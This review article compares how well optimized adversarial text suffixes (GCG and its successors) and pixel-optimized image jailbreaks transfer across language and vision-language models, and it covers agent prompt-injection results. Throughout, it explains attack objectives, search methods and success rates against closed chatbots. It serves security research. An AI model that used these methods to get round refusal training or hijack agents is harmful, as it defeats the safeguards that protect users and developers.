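# Why Optimized Image Jailbreaks Transfer Worse Than Adversarial Text Suffixes

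## What does it mean for a jailbreak to transfer?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, trying pretexts and role-plays until one works. Others come from a numerical search, in which a program repeatedly alters part of the input and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. When the program alters text, it usually produces an adversarial suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string that the attacker appends to the request. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so the program can instead alter the pixels of an image to produce an image jailbreak.

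A jailbreak transfers if it also works on a model that was not used in the search for it. Suffixes and images both work well on the model used for the search, but suffixes transfer better. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that suffixes found on small open models also broke the refusals of commercial chatbots. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested images on more than 40 open VLMs and found almost no transfer. Few would have predicted that suffixes would transfer better. Shortly before the suffix result, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had found that the text searches of the day were too weak to break trained refusals reliably, while images broke them easily.

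### Refusals, open weights and surrogates

A language model first learns from huge amounts of internet text, including objectionable material. Its developers then train it to answer ordinary questions and refuse requests that could cause harm. This second stage, refusal training, makes refusals likely but probably does not delete what the model learned in the first. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, 100 times each and without any attack, to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. For half of the requests, a second language model used as a judge counted at least one of the 100 replies as a real answer; a rough reading by hand put the share at 42%. They hypothesize that refusal training suppresses such answers only probabilistically. If so, a jailbreak only needs to shift probability towards an answer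 the model could already give.

How an attacker does this depends on their access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can run the model privately, calculate the exact probability of any reply, and compute gradients, which measure how that probability would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A closed chatbot returns replies and little else. Some attacks need only those replies, and Nguyen and colleagues include several of them, such as translating the request into a rarely used language or having a second model rephrase it until the chatbot complies. If a search needs gradients, the attacker runs it on an open model, the surrogate, and then sends the finished string or image to the closed one, the target.

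### How a text request reaches the model

When a user sends a harmless request, such as how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the chat software inserts it into a longer text that also contains the developer's instructions. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The layers of the network transform these vectors and produce a probability for each vocabulary entry to be the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

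An adversarial suffix enters at the first of these steps, as characters. Any other chatbot can take the same characters as input, although its tokenizer may split them differently and its embedding table holds different vectors. Zou and colleagues note that their suffixes transferred even to models that represent the same text with completely different tokens.

### How an image reaches the model

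An image goes through more steps than text does. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists the parts of one example, LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023. The software first resizes the image to 336 × 336 pixels, which can itself disturb an attack. A vision encoder called CLIP then cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. An image of height *H* and width *W* yields (*H*/*p*) × (*W*/*p*) patches of side *p* (*Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens*, 2026), so LLaVA-1.5 has 24 × 24, or 576. The encoder turns each patch into a feature vector.

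These vectors do not yet fit the language model, so a projector maps each one into the space of the model's token vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the LLaVA-1.5 paper, replaced the first LLaVA's single linear layer with a small two-layer network as the projector. The 576 projected vectors then join the vectors of the user's words in one sequence, a step that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes as concatenation. The language model, here the open chatbot Vicuna, processes the sequence and answers in text.

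According to *LRCP* (2026), most current VLMs still use this adapter design of encoder, projector and language model. The Prismatic suite, on which Schaeffer and colleagues ran most of their attacks, has the same design. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) introduced the suite to compare choices of encoder, backbone and training.

Each word's vector is a row in the model's table, but a projected image vector can be anything the encoder and projector can produce, and it need not correspond to any word. The model also never has to generate image vectors itself. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training leaves image positions out of the prediction task, so they occur only as input.

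A second design, early fusion, turns images into tokens from the same vocabulary as text. The open example is Meta's Chameleon. According to *MoMa* (2024), it converts a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a codebook of 8,192, which is part of a 65,536-token vocabulary shared with text. A single network, trained from scratch on both images and text, processes the mixed sequence and can produce images as well as read them. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues wrote in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) that the leading proprietary models were moving in this direction.

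Early-fusion models are harder to attack because they convert continuous vectors into discrete codes, and gradients can't pass through that step. Rando and colleagues used a "tokenizer shortcut", a small network that approximates this step and lets gradients through. They tried two versions, and with the shortcut in place, both produced images that worked for about 70% of requests on Chameleon. When the images went through the real tokenizer instead, with the model unchanged, the success rate fell to 47.5% for one version and zero for the other.

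### One objective, two searches

Suffix attacks and image attacks share an objective. Write *a* for the thing the attacker may change, whether suffix or image. Let $x_i$ be the *i*-th harmful request, $y_i$ a compliant answer to it, and $p_m$ the probability that surrogate model *m* assigns. The attacker looks for the *a* that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{i}\log p_m(y_i \mid x_i, a).$$

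The negative logarithm is large when the compliant answer is improbable (about 4.6 at a probability of 1%) and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Summing over requests favors an input that works for many of them. Summing over surrogates favors one that works on several models, which attackers hope will make it work on other models too. Zou and colleagues summed over 25 requests and two to four open models, while Schaeffer and colleagues used up to eight VLMs at once.

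The answer $y_i$ need not be complete. Zou and colleagues used only an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that begins its reply this way tends to continue. On Chameleon, Rando and colleagues found that images optimized for a bare "Sure" worked for at most 19% of requests, compared with about 70% when the opening also referred to the content of the request. Schaeffer and colleagues used both formulaic openings like these and two sets of fuller answers.

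The searches for *a* have much less in common. A text search can't adjust a token slightly and has to replace it with another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, uses the gradient to estimate how every possible replacement at each position in the suffix would change the loss. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from a tiny change to a complete swap, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It draws a few hundred single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best one, so each step changes one token. Then it repeats the process.

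Pixel values are numbers, so the program can change them in steps small enough for the gradient to stay accurate, and it doesn't need a shortlist of candidates. It computes the loss, follows the gradient back through the backbone, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, and adjusts all of them at once in the direction that lowers the loss. Rando and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient and move every pixel by the same small amount. They also don't limit how strange the image may look. In the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, the image has 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 adjustable numbers, compared with 20 tokens in a typical GCG suffix.

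Rando and colleagues also estimate that finding a successful image on Chameleon took about a third of the computation needed to find a successful suffix, even though the image search adjusts about fifty times as many input tokens. The experiments on overfitting address whether this ease on the surrogate is related to the failure on other models.

### Universal attacks and transferable attacks

The two sums in the objective correspond to two properties that are easy to run together. An attack is universal if one string or image works for many different requests. It transfers if it works on a model outside the search. Here are two invented inputs, each optimized on the surrogate alone:

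| Input | Model | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Surrogate | complies | complies | complies |
| P | Target | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Q | Surrogate | complies | refuses | refuses |
| Q | Target | complies | refuses | refuses |

An input can be universal on the surrogate model it was optimized against, meaning it works for many different harmful requests, and still fail on every other model. Another input can transfer to other models but work for only one request. Most image jailbreaks in the literature behave like the first.

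Researchers test universality by trying the finished attack on requests they left out of the search. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix for Llama 2 on 25 requests and then succeeded with it on 84% of 100 new ones. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show whether the suffix works on other models. Rando and colleagues use the heading "transfer attacks" for images that they try on new requests to the same model, which can mislead readers. Their best image, made with ten requests, worked for 72.5% of the new ones, so it is universal, but it had almost no effect on other models.

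### Counting successes

Nearly every result on transfer is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. This rate depends on how success is judged. The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and count every reply without one as a success. But a reply can avoid all these phrases and still be nonsense or answer a different question. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a translation attack scored 96.0% across three models by this method, but 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the replies were. In many cases the chatbot had just translated the request back into English. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also reports that phrase matching agrees poorly with human judgment.

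Image attacks are especially prone to this error because a heavily distorted picture may simply disrupt the model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues, which claimed transfer between VLMs based on phrase matching.

Judge models are better, though they differ among themselves. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of replies. On the first set, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time. The second set is harder because it contains no outright refusals. There, one widely used judge, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, counted many failed attempts as successes: people had marked more than a third of its successes as failures. Such errors inflate the ASR. Mu rates the classifier of the benchmark HarmBench as reliable, but Schaeffer and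 colleagues dropped it because it often contradicted their own reading of the replies. They instead had the model Claude 3 Opus rate each reply from 1 to 5 for being both harmful and helpful, and reported the rescaled rating, which is strictly an average score rather than an ASR.

Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate has to be compared with how often the model complies with no attack at all. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna, which has weak refusals, complied with 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2 with none, as scored by a language model that rated how specific and convincing the replies were. GCG raised these rates to 34% and 18%. Its raw ASR was almost twice as high on Vicuna, but it added more on Llama 2 (18 points, against 10 on Vicuna). With 50 requests and no repeated runs, neither difference deserves much weight. Measuring transfer requires subtracting the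 no-attack rate, because any string or image taken from another model will look successful on a target that rarely refuses.

For images, the fair comparison is with an ordinary picture, which Schaeffer and colleagues use as their baseline. A baseline matters more here than for text because training a language model to accept images can undo some of its refusal training. Schaeffer and colleagues also reran a prompt that Niu and colleagues had presented as an example of successful transfer, and the target VLM gave almost the same answer without any image.

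The number of attempts has to match as well. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, ninety attempts bring this to about 60%. Zou and colleagues checked eight replies per request from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a single compliant one as success, but they set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give one predictable reply. Their results list these success rates side by side, although they do not measure quite the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which system safer, rest on comparisons of this sort. The comparison between suffixes and images also spans studies with different judges, requests and targets, so small differences between their percentages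 are weak evidence. Experiments that try a suffix and an image on the same target, with the same requests and the same judge, are better evidence.

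## How well do text suffixes transfer to closed chatbots?

The 2023 claim that suffixes transfer to closed chatbots is based on tests of three short strings. Zou and colleagues made two of them in separate GCG runs on the open chatbots Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B (7 and 13 billion parameters). They made the third in a run on four models together, both Vicunas and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. Each run used the same 25 harmful requests and lasted 500 steps, and they kept the string with the lowest loss from each. They then added the strings to the end of 388 other requests and tested them on five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1 (listed as Claude-1) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. The table gives the success rates in percent.

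| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best single suffix | 47.4 | 34.5 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

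The first two rows are baselines. Compared with the plain request, the best single suffix raised the success rate by about 46 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 27 on GPT-4 and more than 36 on both Claude-1 and PaLM-2. These are large effects for strings that nobody had tuned on those models. On Claude 2, the best suffix worked for about seven of 388 requests.

### What the 2023 figures count

The last row has the most quoted numbers. "Ensemble" means that the attacker tries four strings on each request (the three suffixes and the joined version) and counts a success if any of them works. A real attacker could do the same, so the figure is a fair measure of risk, but it is not the success rate of a single suffix. On GPT-4, no single string succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests.

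PaLM-2's figures also depend on the researchers having checked eight replies for each input. If 36.1% of requests got at least one compliant reply in eight, as few as 4.5% of all replies could have been compliant. The ensemble gave each request up to 32 chances, so some of the jump from 36.1% to 66.0% may come from repeated sampling rather than from suffixes that complement each other. Still, the plain requests never succeeded on PaLM-2, so the suffixes clearly had an effect.

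The paper's running text gives ensemble success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly different from those in its table. For GPT-4 the difference is 26 requests, enough to put the success rate above half in the running text and below half in the table. The introduction gives a third figure, "up to 84%" for both models. The table is the better source because it breaks the result down by method.

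The row for the best single suffix is also a little optimistic, because the best string is chosen separately for each target. This mattered most on Claude-1, where neither suffix made on Vicuna alone got above 2.6%, while the one made on four models reached 37.6%. Adding Guanaco to the search may have caused the improvement, or the third run may have been luckier, and one run on four models isn't enough to tell which.

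Joining the suffixes into one long string greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often responded by asking what the user meant. On open models not used in the search for suffixes, Zou and colleagues report success close to 100% for several and markedly lower for ChatGLM-6B. One of the near-perfect results, on Pythia-12B, is not evidence that the suffixes work, because that model complied almost as often when the request merely told it to begin by agreeing.

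One author also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. A successful attack on Claude 2 shown in the paper needed a word game before the request. These results show that a suffix can contribute to a stronger attack, but they don't measure the effect of the suffix alone.

The paper cautions that GPT-3.5 may be an unusually easy target for suffixes optimized on Vicuna, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. It also notes that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen requests with a content filter before they reached the model, although the API did not. A low attack success rate on a closed product can therefore reflect a filter around the model as well as the model's own refusals.

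### Open models with stronger refusal training

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The title uses "universal" to mean that a suffix works on every model, which is transfer, rather than on many requests. They found that successful suffixes usually did work on new requests.

The study covers 13 open models. Six had safety training by preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. These six were two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and two versions of Starling-7B. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had no such training.

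Meade and colleagues first repeated the 2023 procedure. They ran GCG three times on each of three surrogate sets (Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and the Vicunas with the Guanacos) to produce nine suffixes. They then measured how much each suffix increased a target's compliance compared with the plain request. They judged compliance with the classifier Llama-Guard, whereas the earlier work had matched phrases. They tested on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which made the test easier than the original in one respect.

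The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and the newer Starling. None of these three models had complied with the plain requests, so an average gain of zero implies that none of the nine suffixes got a harmful answer from any of them. Some suffixes did transfer to the chatbots Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, neither of which had the stronger training. OpenChat-3.5 was an exception, since it resisted the suffixes despite also lacking that training.

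To test whether Vicuna was just a poor surrogate for models of this kind, the researchers ran GCG on the six preference-trained models themselves, singly and in same-family pairs, again with three runs each. No suffix transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, even though the two models share a family and a tokenizer.

This second result is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because the suffixes often failed even on the models they were optimized on. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B raised that model's compliance by only 4 percentage points on average. When the search used both Llama 2 models together, two of the three suffixes elicited no compliance from either model. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and acknowledge that many searches on these models had not found a working suffix by then. Transfer from 7B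 to 13B is more informative because GCG does find working suffixes for the 7B model, though not in every run.

Replications of the single-model results from 2023 varied widely between runs. For Llama-2-7B, the original paper reports 84% on new requests. Three new runs averaged 38.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points, and the best reached 59.7%. For Vicuna-7B, the original figure is 98%, and the new runs averaged 75.8%. All these figures use the original phrase matching, so the change of judge can't explain the gap, though a different random choice of requests might explain part of it. Because runs vary so much, a transfer table based on three strings is a small sample, even though each entry covers 388 requests.

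Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to several open models and to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, so the company could have changed its models between the two studies. Meade and colleagues claim that GCG doesn't reliably (in most runs) find suffixes that break preference-trained models, and that those it finds don't work on most other models. They don't claim that such suffixes don't exist.

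A further experiment suggests why some targets are so much easier. The researchers took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no refusal training, and trained it to imitate the chat version's answers. The copy refused plain requests almost as well as the original, with only 0.2% of its answers harmful across five sets of harmful requests. Yet GCG broke it within the first few steps, while the original took much longer to break. The researchers also tried 63 suffixes from 21 surrogate sets on each target. The best transfer was high for two models that had learned to refuse by imitation and almost nil for Llama-2-7B and Starling. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a suffix.

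However, preference optimization can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 had also gone through it, and suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5 better than to any other closed model on record.

### Later closed models and better searches

The most useful later measurement comes from Luo and Han (2026), who compared 19 jailbreaks in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They gave every suffix attack 15 queries for each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any query succeeded. They also gave the plain requests 15 queries each, so the effect of the suffix can be separated from the effect of asking repeatedly. In the table, AmpleGCG is a model trained on successful suffixes to generate new ones, I-GCG is an improved version of GCG, and DSN is another suffix search. The figures are percentages.

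| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| DSN | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| I-GCG | 74 | 8 | 2 |

The old result holds up on GPT-3.5, where requests succeed 99% of the time with a suffix, but they also succeed 56% of the time without one. In 2023, plain requests succeeded only 1.8% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, but repeated asking alone also raises the success rate. In the same experiments by Luo and Han, the plain-request rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 46% with five queries to 67% with eighty.

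GCG got GPT-4o to comply with eight more requests than plain asking did. A gap that size could be due to chance in a sample of 100, but AmpleGCG and DSN had similar results, which makes a small real effect more likely. On Claude Sonnet 4, none of the four attacks worked better than plain asking.

In the same study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. A handwritten type of attack that disguises the request succeeded on 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 queries each, compared with 8% and 6% for asking plainly. So optimized suffixes in particular had stopped working on these models, and general resistance to jailbreaks seems unlikely to explain why.

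The one apparent exception is Adaptive, an attack that Luo and Han group with the suffixes, which succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. But Adaptive also relies on a prompt template, and its inventors noted that a good template is often enough to jailbreak a model, so optimized tokens may have contributed little to that result.

The researchers ran only pilot tests on the strongest closed models, and the attacks' success rates fell to nearly zero. They attribute this to extensive safety mechanisms inside the products. If they are right, the pilot tests are weak evidence about how well suffixes transfer, because a filter may have blocked attacks that would have worked on the model behind it.

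Better optimizers have not changed the pattern much. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used a refined search to produce one suffix on Vicuna-7B, again from 25 requests and in 500 steps. With a single predictable reply per request, the suffix worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the best single suffix in 2023, though the requests differ and the new test set includes the 25 used in the search. *TAO-Attack* also reports that the suffix beat GCG and I-GCG on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but that absolute rates on those models remained low. A stronger search on the surrogate need not improve transfer. In tests by Luo and Han, I-GCG transferred worse to both OpenAI models than GCG, the method it improves on. Zou and colleagues had already seen transfer decline late in a long run, which is part of the evidence on overfitting.

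The best recent result in favor of transfer depends on using many suffixes. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes found by searching on three open models from different families (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1). The generator learns the general features of successful suffixes and produces new ones in a fraction of a second, without taking the request as input. Mixing three families is meant to reduce the influence of suffixes that exploit a quirk of one model. None of the three models was among the targets.

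The generated suffixes broke 99% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, more than twice the rate of the strongest competing attack with the same number of samples. Here too, a request counts as broken if any sampled suffix works, and the method can supply hundreds, so even a small chance per suffix adds up. But repeated attempts alone probably don't explain the result. In Luo and Han's experiments, 80 plain queries per request broke only 11% on GPT-4o, although the requests were different. So GPT-4o does seem to have suffixes that work on it and that an attacker can find without access to the model, though any given suffix is likely to fail.

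Researchers have summarized this record in opposite ways, each accurate for some targets. Ball (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, calls transfer "empirically well-established", while Rajput and Subramanyam write that GCG-style attacks transfer poorly.

### Prompt injections on models from 2025

For closed models newer than GPT-4o, the most detailed figures come from a different task, prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction, for example by sending a message the user never asked for. This is a stricter test than getting a model to begin its answer with agreement, because the agent has to call the right tool with the right details. The model might normally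 perform the requested action, so the usual refusal training is not the main obstacle.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied such attacks in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used GCG to find 15 tokens to place before the hidden instruction and 15 to place after it, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as surrogate. They then tested these injections on seven other models, in 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They optimized some injections for one combination and others for many at once, and kept only optimization runs that had produced some success on the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent.

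| Model | Optimized for one combination | Optimized for many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Within the Qwen family, a quarter to a third of the injections still worked on a model eight times the size of the surrogate, and only slightly fewer worked on one almost sixty times the size. Nearly all the injections failed on models outside the family. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training matter more than size. By contrast, suffixes failed to transfer even between Llama 2 models, but they had often failed on the surrogate as well.

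The family effect may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction without any optimized tokens succeeded in about 25% of the workplace-chat cases and 20% of the banking cases, and almost never in the other two settings. If the larger Qwen models behave similarly, some of their 22 to 36% comes from the instruction rather than the tokens around it.

The low figure for GPT-5 is also weak evidence of poor transfer, because GPT-5 resisted even attacks aimed directly at it. The researchers had another language model write an injection and revise it after seeing GPT-5's responses. This succeeded less than 5% of the time, partly because GPT-5 tended to ask for clarification before acting.

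The failure doesn't seem limited to nonsense strings. Hofer and colleagues cite a public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model all failed on every closed model. However, they also cite a method that uses reinforcement learning to generate injection suffixes, with high reported success on several frontier models. They note that their own experiment used one surrogate and that optimizing on several could improve transfer. Their results therefore show only how well ordinary GCG suffixes transfer from one small model, a more limited starting point than the 2023 attack had.

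### How much of the decline is a matter of targets

No study has tested newly optimized suffixes from a fixed set of surrogates on successive generations of closed models, using the same requests and judge. Figures from different years are therefore not directly comparable, and part of the apparent decline in transfer comes from the choice of targets. GPT-3.5 appears in nearly all of the jailbreak studies, and in each of those it is the closed model that suffixes break most often. Its results alone would suggest that transfer hasn't declined.

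Attack success fell gradually on OpenAI's models, from 34.5% on GPT-4 with the best single suffix to 15% on GPT-4o with 15 queries. It was less than 2% on GPT-5, though that figure is for prompt injection, a separate task. On Anthropic's models, most of the drop happened before the 2023 paper came out. The best suffix worked on 37.6% of requests for Claude Instant 1 and 1.8% for Claude 2, and rates for later Claude models have stayed near that lower level.

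The strong version of the 2023 claim, that suffixes made on a few small open models will break chatbots in general, was already false for Claude 2, one of the five closed models in the original table. Replications support the narrower claim that suffixes can break some closed models that played no part in the search, sometimes for most requests, and that an attacker who can try many suffixes will do better than one who relies on a single string. That is still a real achievement for a method that needs no access to the target. But a fair comparison with images has to include the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 as well as the 86.6% on GPT-3.5.

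## How badly do image jailbreaks transfer?

No image jailbreak has been shown to transfer as well as the text suffixes did to GPT-3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran the largest search for one that does, on more than 40 open VLMs. Their images jailbroke every model they were optimized on, but almost no others except a few closely related models.

### A search across 40 open models

Most of the models came from the Prismatic suite, which already had several dozen VLMs with different encoders, backbones and training data. Few of their backbones had refusal training, so the researchers built 18 more VLMs by combining six chat models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral with three choices of vision encoder. Two models in this collection can share an encoder, a backbone, both or neither, so comparing them can show whether a shared part helps a jailbreak image transfer.

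The researchers optimized images on three sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The first, AdvBench, came from the 2023 suffix work and had 416 pairs for the search and 104 for testing. Every answer in it opens with the same formula. The second set was the same size and came from conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a model, with the answers edited by hand to comply. The third had 48,000 pairs for the search and 12,000 for testing, spread over 51 harmful topics, with requests written by Claude 3 Opus and answers by Llama 3. If images failed to transfer only because they had been optimized to trigger one formula, the larger and more varied sets should have helped.

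Each search started from either random noise or an ordinary photograph and ran for 50,000 steps. That is a hundred times as many steps as the suffix searches of 2023 used, but each image step takes far less computation.

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Each image broke the model it was optimized on in fewer than 500 steps, and refusal training in the backbone did not noticeably slow this down. The images worked across prompts but had little or no effect on any other model. This held regardless of the text set, the starting picture, or whether the backbones had refusal training, and even when the two models shared an encoder or a backbone. For example, an image that broke one VLM built on Llama 2 had no detectable effect on another VLM built on Llama 2.

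Attacking several models at once is the usual way to improve transfer, and it may have helped the suffixes on Claude Instant 1. Schaeffer and colleagues tried it with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, again on new requests, but failed on every model outside it. Running the search for longer didn't change this. The search also took about as many steps for eight models as for one, and ended at the same loss. So adding models apparently did little to steer the search toward a weakness that VLMs share.

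The study could have missed a transfer effect of a few points. Its main measure is a rescaled rating from Claude 3 Opus, where 100% means fully harmful and helpful replies. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that success scores on many of their VLMs fluctuate by about 10 points in either direction even without an adversarial image, because the models sample their replies at random. An effect as large as the best single suffix had on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 would be hard to miss, even though the suffix figures count requests and the study's scores are average ratings.

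The researchers leave open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist, and they acknowledge that limited computing resources kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. Still, the negative result rests on broader evidence than the positive result for text did in 2023, when that result depended on three strings.

### Near-identical models

After their jailbreaks failed to transfer to ordinary targets, Schaeffer and colleagues tried easier ones. They used four Prismatic VLMs that had the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone and random initial projector weights, and differed only in training data. The first was trained on the LLaVA-1.5 data, and the other three on that data plus one or both of two additional datasets.

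An image optimized on the first model partly worked on the other three. It raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. On the judge's original scale of 1 to 5, their scores rose from 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, compared with 4.5 on the first model. An average in the middle of the scale can mean either that the target complied fully with some requests or that it complied partially with most of them.

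The second test used a single VLM at different points in its training. The researchers optimized an image on the version that had gone through its training data once (one epoch), then tried it on versions trained further on the same data, for a total of 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The image worked less well the longer the model had trained. After three epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. That difference is no larger than the random fluctuation the researchers describe, so the effect may have disappeared.

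The result of a third test is harder to reconcile with the other two. Developers can train an adapter VLM in two stages, adjusting only the projector first and then the projector and backbone together. They can also skip the first stage, and Prismatic's developers found that the resulting one-stage models perform just as well. An image that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized on a one-stage model did not transfer at all to the two-stage version, even though both models had started from the same encoder, backbone and projector values.

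Training on more data or for more epochs also changes a model's weights, but some transfer remained after those changes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage in effect gives joint training a different starting projector. They infer that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model. The result is consistent with this inference, but it comes from one pair of models, and they did not vary the projector separately.

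The last experiment used all nine of these related models: the original one-stage model, three trained on additional data, four trained for additional epochs and one trained in two stages. For each target, the researchers optimized images on one, two or eight of the others.

| Target | Surrogates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same start, additional training data | One | Partial transfer, about 15% to 40–60% |
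| Same model after three epochs | One | About 40%, baseline about 30% |
| Two-stage version | One or eight | No transfer |
| Any of the other eight relatives | Eight | Score near the ceiling |
| Ordinary VLMs | One or eight | Little or no transfer |

Larger groups of surrogates do help if they closely resemble the target, but an attacker will rarely have such a group. Several of the targets even lay between their surrogates. For example, the researchers attacked the model at 1.25 and 2 epochs, among others, to break it at 1.5. An outsider has no neighboring checkpoints of a closed product, but may have a better chance if the developer started from a published model.

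Researchers also cannot easily tell in advance which models are similar enough for a jailbreak to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". Before the test, the two-stage model would surely have counted as highly similar to the one-stage model, since they share an architecture, encoder, original backbone and projector initialization.

### Images and suffixes from Chameleon

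All of these models use the adapter design. Rando and colleagues found the same transfer failure in early-fusion models, and they tested suffixes as well as images. On their surrogate, Chameleon-7B, the best image succeeded on 72.5% of new requests, compared with 50% for the best GCG suffix and 2.5% for the requests alone.

They then tried these images and suffixes on Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter VLM built on Llama 3. They made the six images with one, ten or twenty requests and one of their two versions of the tokenizer shortcut. The table gives success rates in percent.

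| Input made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Each of the six images | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Suffix made with one request | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| Suffix made with ten requests | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Suffix made with twenty requests | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The images and suffixes share a surrogate, targets, requests and judges, so their results can be compared unusually directly. On LLaVA-1.6, 8 of 80 requests succeeded with the images, compared with 7 for the plain requests and 33 with the best suffix. The model also refused slightly more often with an image than without one.

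The suffixes were far from reliable, though. The one optimized on twenty requests succeeded on only six requests against LLaVA-1.6, fewer than with no attack. On the surrogate, Chameleon-7B, it had done almost as well as the best suffix (46.3% against 50%), so success on the surrogate did not predict success on the target. Each row of the table is based on a single suffix, and GCG's results vary a lot between runs, so the number of requests may have had little to do with the difference.

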